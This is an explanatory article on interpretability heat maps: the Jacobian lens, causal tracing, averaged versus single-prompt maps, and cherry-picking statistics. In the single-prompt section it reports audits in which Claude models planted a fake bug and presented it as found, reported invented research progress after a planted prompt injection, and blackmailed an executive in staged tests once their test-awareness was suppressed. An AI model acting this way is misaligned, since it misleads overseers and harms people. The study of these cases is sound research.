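# Single-prompt and averaged heat maps in interpretability papers: what each can show

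## What the heat maps show and how they are made

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Researchers studying language models often present their results as a heat map, which is a grid of coloured squares. One side lists the words of a text, and the other lists either the model's layers or a few words the researchers chose to track. A heat map may show results from one text or an average over hundreds of texts. The two kinds can look identical, but they support different conclusions about how general a mechanism is.

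### From a text to a grid of activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is the text that someone gives the model, and each token in it has a position, which is its place in the order.

At each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of stages called layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. A layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, processes the information already at the position. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position on one prompt. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table, the unembedding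 matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Information moves only forward through the text, so the activation at the second position depends only on the first two tokens. A concept that appears "early" in a map can therefore reflect only the tokens up to that position.

A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 of these activations, each thousands of numbers long. A heat map reduces each activation to a single number, shown as a colour. Below, a *map* is a heat map of this kind, and a *cell* is one of its squares. A *keyword* is a vocabulary token that the author chose to track across the map. A *single-prompt map* comes from one prompt. In an *averaged map*, each cell is the mean over many prompts whose positions the author has matched up.

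### A small map built by hand

This example uses invented numbers. The prompt is "The animal that spins webs", and each word is one token. A method turns any activation into a ranking of the whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with the word most strongly present at rank 1. We choose three keywords and look up each one's rank at each position in layer 20 of a 30-layer model.

| Layer 20 | The | animal | that | spins | webs |
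|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *spider* | 21,400 | 310 | 95 | 6 | 1 |
| *silk* | 19,800 | 2,700 | 1,900 | 40 | 3 |
| *eight* | 15,000 | 9,200 | 8,800 | 2,400 | 310 |

Replacing each number with a shade, darkest for rank 1, produces a keyword-by-position map. The *spider* row darkens at "spins" and is darkest at "webs", although the word "spider" does not appear in the prompt.

For the layer-by-position variant, keep one keyword, *spider*, and let the rows be layers.

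| *spider* | The | animal | that | spins | webs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28 | 26,000 | 2,900 | 4,100 | 240 | 38 |
| Layer 20 | 21,400 | 310 | 95 | 6 | 1 |
| Layer 10 | 24,000 | 17,800 | 20,100 | 9,500 | 11,200 |

The layer 20 row is the same as the *spider* row of the earlier table. Both tables are slices through the same three-dimensional block of numbers (keyword, layer, position), and a flat map has to either fix one dimension or summarize across it. Summarizing can change the result considerably. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of unrelated words. They counted a word as present if its best rank anywhere in a band of middle layers was 25 or better. By that count, about six of the words already read were present at any one comma, compared with one or two at any single layer.

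Colour can also represent a score instead of rank. In *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the shade shows how far each token's score falls below the top token's. Gurnee and colleagues use rank in their map of the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which follows the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 through Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In another of their maps, with list words as rows and commas as columns, colour shows the probability that a word ranks in the top 25, which takes more than one list to estimate. Elsewhere, "probability" can mean the model's own probability for a token on one prompt, which is a different quantity. Colour can also show a causal effect, which is how much altering the activation behind a cell changes the model's answer.

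### Filling the cells with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, supplies the ranking that the invented example took for granted. Gurnee and colleagues start from small changes. Nudge the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a tiny nudge the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian holds the proportions: the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the activation. The lens for a layer is the average of these matrices:

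$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over starting positions, present and later positions, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens sampled from text like the model's training data. This gives one fixed matrix per layer.

The code differs slightly from what the formula suggests. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the method to a family of models called Mamba, explains that the estimator weights prompts equally and averages over starting positions but sums over the later ones. For sequences of equal length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens, if every position counts), which the normalisation in the next step cancels.

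To read an activation, multiply it by the matrix, which carries it into the coordinates of the final layer, and then apply the model's own last operations:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting these probabilities gives a list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, an older method that works well near the output and badly in earlier layers.

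*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a keyword's rank depends on the inner product between the activation and a direction belonging to that keyword. The higher the product, the higher the keyword's score. Softmax and the rescaling don't affect rank, because softmax preserves the order of the scores and the rescaling divides them all by the same positive number. Rank is relative, so a cell can turn pale even when the keyword's own score stays the same, because other tokens now score higher.

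The interactive figure in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues shows how keywords are chosen for such a map. The prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". One panel shows the top-ranked token for every layer and position, and a heat map below it shows the ranks of tokens the user has selected, or "pinned". In the published view, *halfway* and *done* follow the progress of the count, while *thoughts* and *consciousness* stay near the top until the last few layers, where the top ranks switch to the token the model is about to produce. In the companion code, *jacobian-lens*, clicking a cell pins its top token. A word can therefore appear in the heat map because someone saw it rank highly on that same prompt.

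A pin also tracks one spelling, not a concept. *The Jacobian lens*, an anonymous tutorial that runs a lens on a small Qwen model, uses the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" (the season after summer is...) as an example. The pinned token for English *autumn* reached rank 9 at best. French *automne*, which the tool tracked only by its first piece, stayed at 999, the bottom of the scale, so someone who had pinned only the French word would have seen an empty map.

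### Filling the cells by causal tracing

In a causal tracing heat map, each cell shows the result of an experiment. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model, recalls facts. Their running example is a sentence about the Space Needle that the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure runs the model on the same prompt under three conditions.

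In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter stores every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer, so that the model can no longer identify the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corruption but puts back the clean activation at a single layer and position, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information needed for the answer.

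Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the original answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the corruption is $P[o] - P_*[o]$. The indirect effect of one activation is

$$\text{IE}(\ell,t) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_{\ell,t}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where the first term is the probability in the restored run. With invented numbers: if the answer has probability 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 after corruption and 0.45 after restoration, the total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect 0.35. That 0.35 colours one cell, and the experimenter repeats the restored run for every other cell. Values below zero are possible too, when putting the clean activation back makes the answer even less likely.

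Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise at three times that of the token vectors, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47% over 1,000 prompts. With much weaker noise, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small for the restored run to reveal anything. Some cells represent more than one layer. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block did almost nothing, so for their maps of those components they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. A cell labelled layer 17 in such a map covers layers 13 to 22.

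### Averaging in the instrument and averaging in the evidence

"We averaged over 1,000 prompts" can describe two largely unrelated procedures. Meng and colleagues computed a separate causal trace for each of 1,000 factual prompts and averaged the traces, which pointed to the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The evidence for that result comes from all 1,000 prompts. Gurnee and colleagues also used 1,000 texts, but to build the lens. They can then apply its matrix to a single arithmetic prompt, and the resulting map is evidence about that prompt.

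The J-lens is calibrated on many texts, but a map made by applying it to one prompt shows only what happened on that prompt. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a page on a public site for exploring models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, so a visitor can load one, type in a sentence and read off the result. The calibration texts need not mention spiders or sums, and they are not evidence about whether 21 shows up before 42 in other calculations. The arithmetic figure has sliders for changing the numbers in the sum, but each setting produces another single-prompt map.

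The lens averages Jacobians over unrelated texts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging is meant to leave the general part. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of texts from 1 to 1,000 and found that the lens already beat the logit lens at 10, with modest gains after that. Going from 100 texts to 1,000 would make the lens a little better but would not add prompts to the heat map.

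Some parts of the calibration text also contribute more than others. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small minority of pairs accounts for most of the total. Most of these pairs are positions acting on themselves or their near neighbours, and the rest involve a few positions that influence, or receive influence from, much of the text. Keeping only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made the lens better at finding the right intermediate concepts. They also prove that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the averaged Jacobian would be exactly the best linear predictor, in the least-squares sense, of the average final-layer vector to come. Real activations are only approximately Gaussian, and the error grows with distance from the output, which would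 explain why readouts in roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise.

Flaws of this sort carry over into every map made with the lens. If it misreads early layers, averaging its output over a thousand new prompts gives a very stable misreading. (How well the lens transfers to other models is a separate matter; one LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found it worse than the logit lens at recovering GPT-2's next token, a task at which Gurnee and colleagues also found it weak.)

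Causal tracing adds random noise, so Meng and colleagues repeated the process ten times on each text with fresh noise. Even their heat map for the single Space Needle sentence is therefore an average over ten corruptions of it.

### Reading and intervening

Making a J-lens map does not change the model's computation. The model runs once on the prompt, and the lens translates the activations afterwards. The lens consists of derivatives, which describe effects, but these are average effects over generic text. The map therefore cannot show whether the model uses *spider* to answer this question about webs, and *J-Space* is right to insist on a further intervention.

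Gurnee and colleagues made that intervention by swapping the amounts of two lens directions in the activations, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. On a prompt asking for the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, swapping *spider* for *ant* changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. So on that prompt, the word in the map corresponded to something the model was using.

A dark row in a J-lens map does not always mark a representation that the model needs for the task. In another experiment, researchers showed the model Spanish passages without naming the language and set it several tasks. *Spanish* appeared in the lens at similar rates in every task. When they swapped it for *French*, the model named the wrong language, and it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue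 the passage. Maps of these tasks would all have a dark *Spanish* row, though the model could do without that representation in the continuation task. The experiment covered only eight passages, but one clear case is enough to show that a J-lens map alone can't establish a representation's causal role.

Causal tracing intervenes in every cell, so its colours measure effects on the answer. They do not show what the activations contain. A dark cell shows that restoring an activation brought "Seattle" back, but it could look the same whether that activation carried the name of the city, the identity of the tower or some feature with no name.

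## Deciding which claim the figure has to support

Suppose an author prints a J-lens map of the prompt "The animal that spins webs" with a dark *spider* row. The sentence next to it could make any of five claims:

1. The word *spider* can show up inside the model before anyone writes it.
2. On this prompt, the model uses that representation to reach its answer.
3. On riddles of this kind, the unnamed animal ranks high on average.
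4. The unnamed animal ranks high on most riddles of this kind.
5. The same would happen on riddles nobody has tried, on other kinds of question or in other models.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. A word can appear without affecting the answer, as *Spanish* did when the model continued a Spanish passage. An effect on one prompt may be absent on another, and a high average may come from a minority of prompts. The author therefore has to choose a claim before deciding whether to show one prompt or many.

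### Mean, spread and prevalence

Write $S(c,x)$ for the value of cell $c$ on prompt $x$. A single-prompt map shows $S(c,x)$ for one $x$ and every $c$. To say anything about prompts in general, the author first has to name a population $P$, such as "two-step factual questions that the model answers correctly". Three quantities then describe it:

$$\mu(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[S(c,x)] \qquad \sigma(c)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[(S(c,x)-\mu(c))^2\big]} \qquad \pi=\Pr_{x\sim P}[A(x)=1]$$

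For each cell $c$, $\mu(c)$ is the mean value across prompts and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation. The prevalence $\pi$ is the share of prompts whose maps show the pattern. Computing it requires a rule $A(x)$ that equals 1 if the map of prompt $x$ shows the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The rule could be "this cell is at least 0.10" or "*spider* reaches rank 25 or better in the middle layers before the last token". An averaged map shows an estimate of $\mu(c)$ in each cell, but not $\sigma(c)$ or $\pi$.

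Here are four invented prompts in four invented scenarios. The values are indirect effects for a single cell, and a prompt shows the pattern if its value is at least 0.10.

| Scenario | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Spread | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
| Split | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
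| One outlier | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 25% |
| One reversal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 75% |

In an averaged map, this cell would have the same shade in all four scenarios. Reporting the spread helps, but the outlier and reversal scenarios have the same mean and spread, even though the pattern holds on one prompt in the outlier scenario and three in the reversal scenario. Raising the threshold to 0.25 drops the uniform scenario from 100% to 0% and leaves the others unchanged, so the author should choose the threshold before counting.

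The mean does put a floor under the prevalence. If no value can exceed $M$ and the threshold is $\tau$, prompts with the pattern contribute at most $M$ each to the average and the rest contribute less than $\tau$. That gives

$$\pi \ge \frac{\mu-\tau}{M-\tau}$$

With a mean of 0.20, a threshold of 0.10 and a maximum of 1, at least 11% of prompts must be above the threshold. The mean would have to exceed 0.55 to guarantee that a majority are. Averaged causal traces are unlikely to reach that level, because the corruption that Meng and colleagues used lowered the probability of the right answer by only 18.5 percentage points on average, which leaves little for a restoration to recover.

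The gap between the mean and the typical prompt also appears in real data. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) gave four models short Python functions in which a comment or name contradicted the code, for example by using "odd" where the code tested for "even". They copied single activations between runs on the consistent and contradictory versions and measured how much this shifted the model's answer preference. Their heat map for one pair of prompts shows strong effects at the changed word in early layers, at an intermediate token in later layers, and at the last token in layers near the output.

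They call this map representative, and they support the order of the layers with 720 runs, in which the effect typically peaked around layer 2 at the changed word, layers 10 to 11 at intermediate tokens and layers 23 to 26 at the last token. The phrase "a few intermediate tokens" fits the mean number of intermediate tokens with a substantial effect, which was 3.67 per run. But the median was one, so at least half the runs had one such token or none.

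An author can plot prevalence directly by averaging $A(x)$, a string of zeros and ones, instead of the raw values. Gurnee and colleagues did this in their map of word lists.

### What each kind of map supports

| Claim | Single-prompt map | Averaged map | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern can occur | Yes, if the method reads the activations correctly | Partly: for each cell, some prompt reaches at least the mean, but perhaps no prompt shows the whole pattern | A check that the method doesn't create the pattern |
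| It matters causally on this prompt | Causal tracing: yes, for the corruption used. J-lens: no | No | An intervention on this prompt |
| It holds on average | No | Yes, for the population sampled | A stated population, a sampling rule and the uncertainty of the mean |
| It holds on most prompts | No | Only if the mean is very high | A count of the prompts that show it |
| It holds beyond the prompts sampled | No | For new prompts from the same population, if the sample was random | Tests on other kinds of prompt and other models |

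An averaged causal map can't support a causal claim about one prompt. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. At the first level, a researcher observes activations and can show that those in a given layer predict whether the model will refuse. At the second, the researcher changes activations on a set of prompts and can show that this alters how often the model refuses. The highest level concerns a particular case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with.

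A J-lens map supports a claim about what was observed, and an averaged causal trace supports a claim about average effects. In the split scenario above, the average effect is 0.20, but the activation has no effect on two of the four prompts. Someone who knows only the average can't tell whether their own prompt is one of those two.

Joshi and colleagues think claims about what would have happened on one prompt under an intervention nobody ran are largely unverifiable. With a language model, however, a researcher can often run the intervention. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that one can compute a component's effect exactly for a fixed prompt and corruption. In their notation, the score depends on the component, the clean prompt and its corrupted version. A single-prompt causal map therefore supports a claim about that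 prompt under that corruption, and a different corruption could give a different map.

"Matters" can also mean either that an activation is enough to recover the answer or that the model needs it. If restoring an activation in the corrupted run brings "Seattle" back, that activation was enough to recover the answer in that run. The model may still not need it, because another route could carry the same information. Testing for need requires damaging the activation in a clean run and seeing whether the answer changes. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests.

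A claim that goes beyond the sampled prompts can generalise to more prompts of the same kind or to prompts of a different kind. A random sample of animal riddles supports conclusions about other animal riddles, within a margin of error, but however large it is, it can't show what happens with riddles about countries. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes (classifiers trained on activations) that fail on new kinds of text.

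Extending a claim to other models is also difficult, because layer 20 in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways a mechanism in one model might correspond to one in another. In its experiments, developmental milestones were highly correlated across models, with slight differences in timing. So a claim about when a mechanism develops during training might apply to other models even where a claim about its exact layer does not.

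### The case for a single prompt

A single-prompt map shows each token separately. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to plant a fake one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens showed *panic* at the comma where the model changed course and *fake* on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. No other transcript has that comma, so averaging over transcripts would probably lose the detail that makes the map informative.

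Maps like this are good at suggesting hypotheses. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this point about the J-lens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic asked him to write. He considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about why a model did something, but less useful for validating them. He would count a readout that suggests something interesting as some evidence, but not as conclusive.

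His reasons concern the errors the lens can make. He expects noise and false positives because averaging Jacobians over general text is a crude way to find a concept's direction. He expects other false positives when people misinterpret a correct readout. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and the model's reasoning doesn't always pass through representations the lens can read. Nobody has measured how often false positives occur, and he asks for that data. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of the top words at some positions and haven't systematically studied how often this happens.

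A finding from Nanda's own group shows how a hypothesis from one map can develop. The group examined J-lens readouts from Qwen 3.6 27B, which has many Chinese tokens in its vocabulary, on lines of verse such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. At the break, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared, and words like "song" or "poem" followed shortly after. Perhaps the model was identifying the kind of text.

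The original map gave the group something to test. They then looked at other text and found the tokens on crossword clues, puns and gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. When they pushed activations away from these tokens' directions on six prompts, with 50 responses to each, the model became worse at recognising puns, verse and wordplay. Nanda calls the results preliminary. The researchers had chosen the six prompts because the tokens were prominent there, and removing the directions instead of pushing against them had little effect.

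One prompt can also refute a universal claim, such as the claim that any quantity a model uses will show up in its J-lens map. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some information about line length, yet no number appeared in the J-lens readout. When they asked for the line length directly, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. Ten other passages behaved similarly.

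This works because the claim was about what the lens shows. A pale row is much weaker evidence against "the model always represents the line length", since the representation may be there without the lens detecting it.

Sometimes the question is about one incident. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress. The J-lens readout inside the fabricated results was full of words such as *fake*, *injection* and *fraud*, which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading. An average over a thousand other searches would not show why the model ignored these results,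 but an intervention on this transcript would strengthen the explanation.

Rare patterns can matter too. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After they removed the lens directions for words such as *fake* and *fictional*, which signal that the model suspects a test, it did in 13 of 180. A 7% rate would look pale in a map of averages, but it is a serious result for a safety team. Nanda cautions that removing these directions may also stop the model from *writing* that the scenario is fake, which alone could change what it does next.

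### The case for averaging

The main argument for an average is that it estimates something about a population, which a single-prompt map can't do even when it is perfectly accurate about its own prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed exact causal effects for the connections between components of GPT-2 small on two standard tasks. The spread from prompt to prompt was often close to half the mean, so with a mean effect of 0.20, values of 0.10 and 0.30 would be unremarkable. For the fast approximations that researchers use on larger models, the spread often exceeded the mean. A map of one prompt can't show where in the spread that prompt falls.

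Averages also show when a single example makes an effect look more reliable than it is. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts asking for France's capital, language and continent, and swapped the lens direction for *France* with the one for *China*. In their illustration, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They then repeated the experiment with four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words) and sixteen questions. The swap produced the answer for the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%).

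Sometimes the example shown is typical. The spider-to-ant swap belongs to a family of two-step factual questions. On 50 of these, with replacement concepts chosen at random from the same category, swapping worked in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Both illustrations look equally convincing on the page, and readers can tell only from the counts that the spider-to-ant swap is typical of its population and the other example is not.

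### Why "the model does X" says too much

Claims such as "GPT-2 recalls facts in its middle layers" and "Claude works out 21 before 42" leave out which prompts were tested, how often the pattern appeared and what intervention was used. Readers will assume they describe what the model normally does. A single-prompt map can't support that reading because it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs. An averaged map can't support it alone either, because the map for a typical prompt may look nothing like the average. Even a count of the prompts that show the pattern wouldn't establish that the claim describes the process correctly, since a different process inside the model could produce the same pattern.

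Such wording is common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count comes from a pilot study and depends on how they classified verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use by convention without intending a strong causal claim. They also found that some papers stated results from one kind of data as if they held generally.

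The France experiment shows how much the omitted details can matter. The general claim "Claude passes concepts to later computations through representations that the J-lens can read" fits countries well, because swaps worked most reliably for them, but it fits number words poorly. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or uses directions that don't line up with the lens's directions for number tokens. If the first explanation is right, the general claim is false for numbers. If the second is right, the claim could be close to true, and the failure would come from the lens.

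## Choosing the prompts and keywords to show

Readers can tell that the France prompt worked better than most of the 192 trials only because Gurnee and colleagues published the trials. When a paper prints one map and no other results, the map's value as evidence depends on how the author chose the prompt and keywords.

### Six ways to choose a prompt

Suppose an author has 200 animal riddles like "The animal that spins webs" and room for one map.

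| Procedure | What the map supports | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt tried | The pattern occurs, and the author didn't have to search for it | Who wrote the prompt, and whether a failure would have gone into the paper |
| Clearest of many | The pattern can occur, and this is its best case | How many prompts the author examined, how many showed the pattern, and what "clearest" means |
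| Random draw | Weak but fair evidence about the population | The population, the random seed and any draws the author discarded |
| One per category | The pattern isn't confined to one category | Who chose the categories, and how the author picked within each |
| Closest to the average | What the averaged map looks like on a real prompt | How the author measured distance, and how close the closest prompt is |
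| Deliberate failure | The pattern isn't universal | How the author found the failure, and how many other prompts failed |

The first prompt an author tries is rarely random, because people tend to write examples they expect to work, with a famous subject and a short answer. If that prompt fails, the author will probably write another, so the "first prompts" in published papers are mostly the ones that succeeded.

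Picking the clearest map also hides two kinds of error. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) repeat a point from earlier work that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from a faulty explanation method or from a model that reasoned badly. An author who discards the odd-looking maps removes the evidence of both errors, so the model looks sensible to readers and the lens looks reliable.

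In the France experiment, showing a map for one prompt from each category (countries, months, animals and number words) would have given readers a chance to see that the swap works less well for number words. The author still has to pick each prompt at random, or the figure will show only the best case from each category.

Even the prompt closest to the average may not be close to it. In the split scenario, where half the prompts had an effect and half had none, every prompt is equally far from the average. Showing one prompt from each half would then be more honest.

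Failure cases are useful because authors have little incentive to publish them. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". It argues that hand-picked examples are acceptable as illustrations, but that a method shouldn't be judged by its best performance. It also warns that cherry-picking may steer the field towards methods that can't explain complex processes, and recommends testing on random or deliberately difficult cases.

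### What a search can turn up

Suppose a map with no mechanism behind it looks convincing 5% of the time. (The figure is invented.) If the author searches $N$ unrelated prompts, the chance of finding at least one convincing map is

$$1 - 0.95^N$$

This probability is 5% for one prompt, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. Readers can't tell from the map alone whether the author searched through several prompts or tried only one.

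An author who also tries three bands of layers on each of the twenty prompts has looked at 60 maps, and the chance of at least one fluke rises to 95% if the maps are independent. They won't be fully independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and reworded prompts tend to succeed or fail together. This lowers the chance of at least one fluke, but it also means that flukes come in groups, so a second convincing example is weak confirmation if it is a rewording of the first.

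*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives an older example from another field. Researchers use the archive's data sets to test methods for classifying time series, and some papers reported results on only part of it, such as 48 of 85 data sets, without saying why. To show the danger, the archive's maintainers took an idea with no merit and made it look very good by reporting only twenty data sets that they had picked to favor it. They don't accuse anyone of cheating, and they allow that other researchers may have chosen data sets on a whim unrelated to accuracy. But when a paper doesn't explain its choice, readers can't rule out that the data sets were picked to improve the results.

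When results vary randomly, an author can choose the most favorable one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies systems that automatically describe a model's features from examples of text. For one feature of a model called Apertus-8B, five draws of examples led to five descriptions, including "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names, places, or technical terms". On one metric, the descriptions scored between −0.47 and 0.53, with a mean of 0.05. An author who kept only the best draw would report a score about ten times the mean. The paper presents this feature as an example of instability, so it is also a selected case and doesn't show how often features vary this much.

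### What random prompts can establish

If a share $\pi$ of the population shows the pattern, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn prompts all show it is $\pi^n$. Suppose three random prompts do. If the true prevalence were 30%, this would happen only 2.7% of the time, so 30% is hard to believe. If it were 50%, it would happen 12.5% of the time, which isn't rare enough to exclude. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the prevalence at which the chance is exactly 5%:

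$$\pi^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random prompts, all showing the pattern | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

A pattern that appears on one random prompt could therefore still fail on 19 prompts out of 20. If it appears on all of ten random prompts, that is more than enough to support "most prompts". The calculation assumes that the author fixed $n$ and the rule for recognising the pattern before looking at the results, and reported every prompt drawn.

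This bound doesn't apply to hand-picked prompts, because $\pi^n$ is no longer the chance of seeing what the author saw. Someone who keeps searching until three prompts show the pattern will end up with three whether the prevalence is 90% or 1%, so those prompts rule out only a prevalence of zero. Adding more hand-picked prompts doesn't help, so ten such maps don't support the 74% bound in the table.

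Selected maps can still provide some evidence of how common a pattern is if the paper records how they were found. Suppose the author drew twenty riddles at random and only the three on the page showed the pattern. The best estimate of the prevalence is then 15%, with a lower bound of about 4%. A reader who mistook the three maps for a random sample would have put the lower bound at 37%.

If a paper picks one random prompt from each of four categories and all four show the pattern, the bound is 47%, but it applies to the average of the four prevalences, with each category counted equally. This is because the chance that all four show the pattern is the product of the four prevalences, which can't exceed the fourth power of their mean. For any single category, the bound is still 5%.

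### Writing the rule down before looking

Showing the clearest map is a selection rule only if the author decided in advance how to measure clarity. The clearest map could be the one with the darkest single cell or the one with the largest contrast between the middle layers and the rest, and the two maps may come from different prompts.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study this problem for a different kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €5,000 more". Many such changes can be valid at once. The researchers define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one under the rule the provider is supposed to follow.

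In the paper's example, a model rejects a woman's loan application and there are five valid explanations. The rule is to prefer the explanation that changes the fewest features, and that one gives her a slightly higher income and a different gender. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender could instead show an explanation that changes her income, job type and age. This is cherry-picking under the rule. But the lender can look at all five explanations and then announce a different rule, the smallest overall distance from the original application, which ranks the one that hides gender first. Because that criterion is standard, nobody reading the explanation would see anything wrong.

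An outside auditor has little chance of detecting cherry-picking. In experiments by Hinns and colleagues, ordinary variation among valid explanations often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did, and cherry-picking was hard to detect even with full access to the procedure. They conclude that safeguards should focus on standard, reproducible procedures instead of detection afterwards. Their experiments didn't involve heat maps, but an author choosing among prompts, layers and keywords has the same kind of freedom. Recording the population, the random seed and the measure of clarity in a dated file removes much of that freedom. Publishing the code for the figure does less, because it reproduces only the published map and not the ones the author left out.

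Authors who want to be open about how they chose their examples may not have kept the necessary records. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested whether three language models, asked to explain an agent's actions, would rationalise wrong ones. They did so in 80% to 95% of cases, with 20 cases per model. The paper admits that its logs don't record how those 20 cases were selected in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking. It also separates this flaw from the small sample, which makes it impossible to say which model is worse. Not knowing how the cases were selected casts doubt on the 80% to 95% figure itself, and a confidence interval wouldn't remove that doubt because it measures only random sampling error.

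### Keywords are a second selection

Readers know that someone chose the prompt, but they are less likely to notice that someone also chose the rows of a keyword map, often from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens and after seeing which tokens ranked highly.

Take a map with 100 positions and 50 layers, which has 5,000 cells, and say that a keyword "appears" in a cell if it is among the ten top-ranked tokens there. Suppose every token were equally likely to be on each list and the cells were independent. With $s$ keywords, $C$ cells, lists of length $k$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the expected number of appearances is

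$$\frac{s\,C\,k}{V}$$

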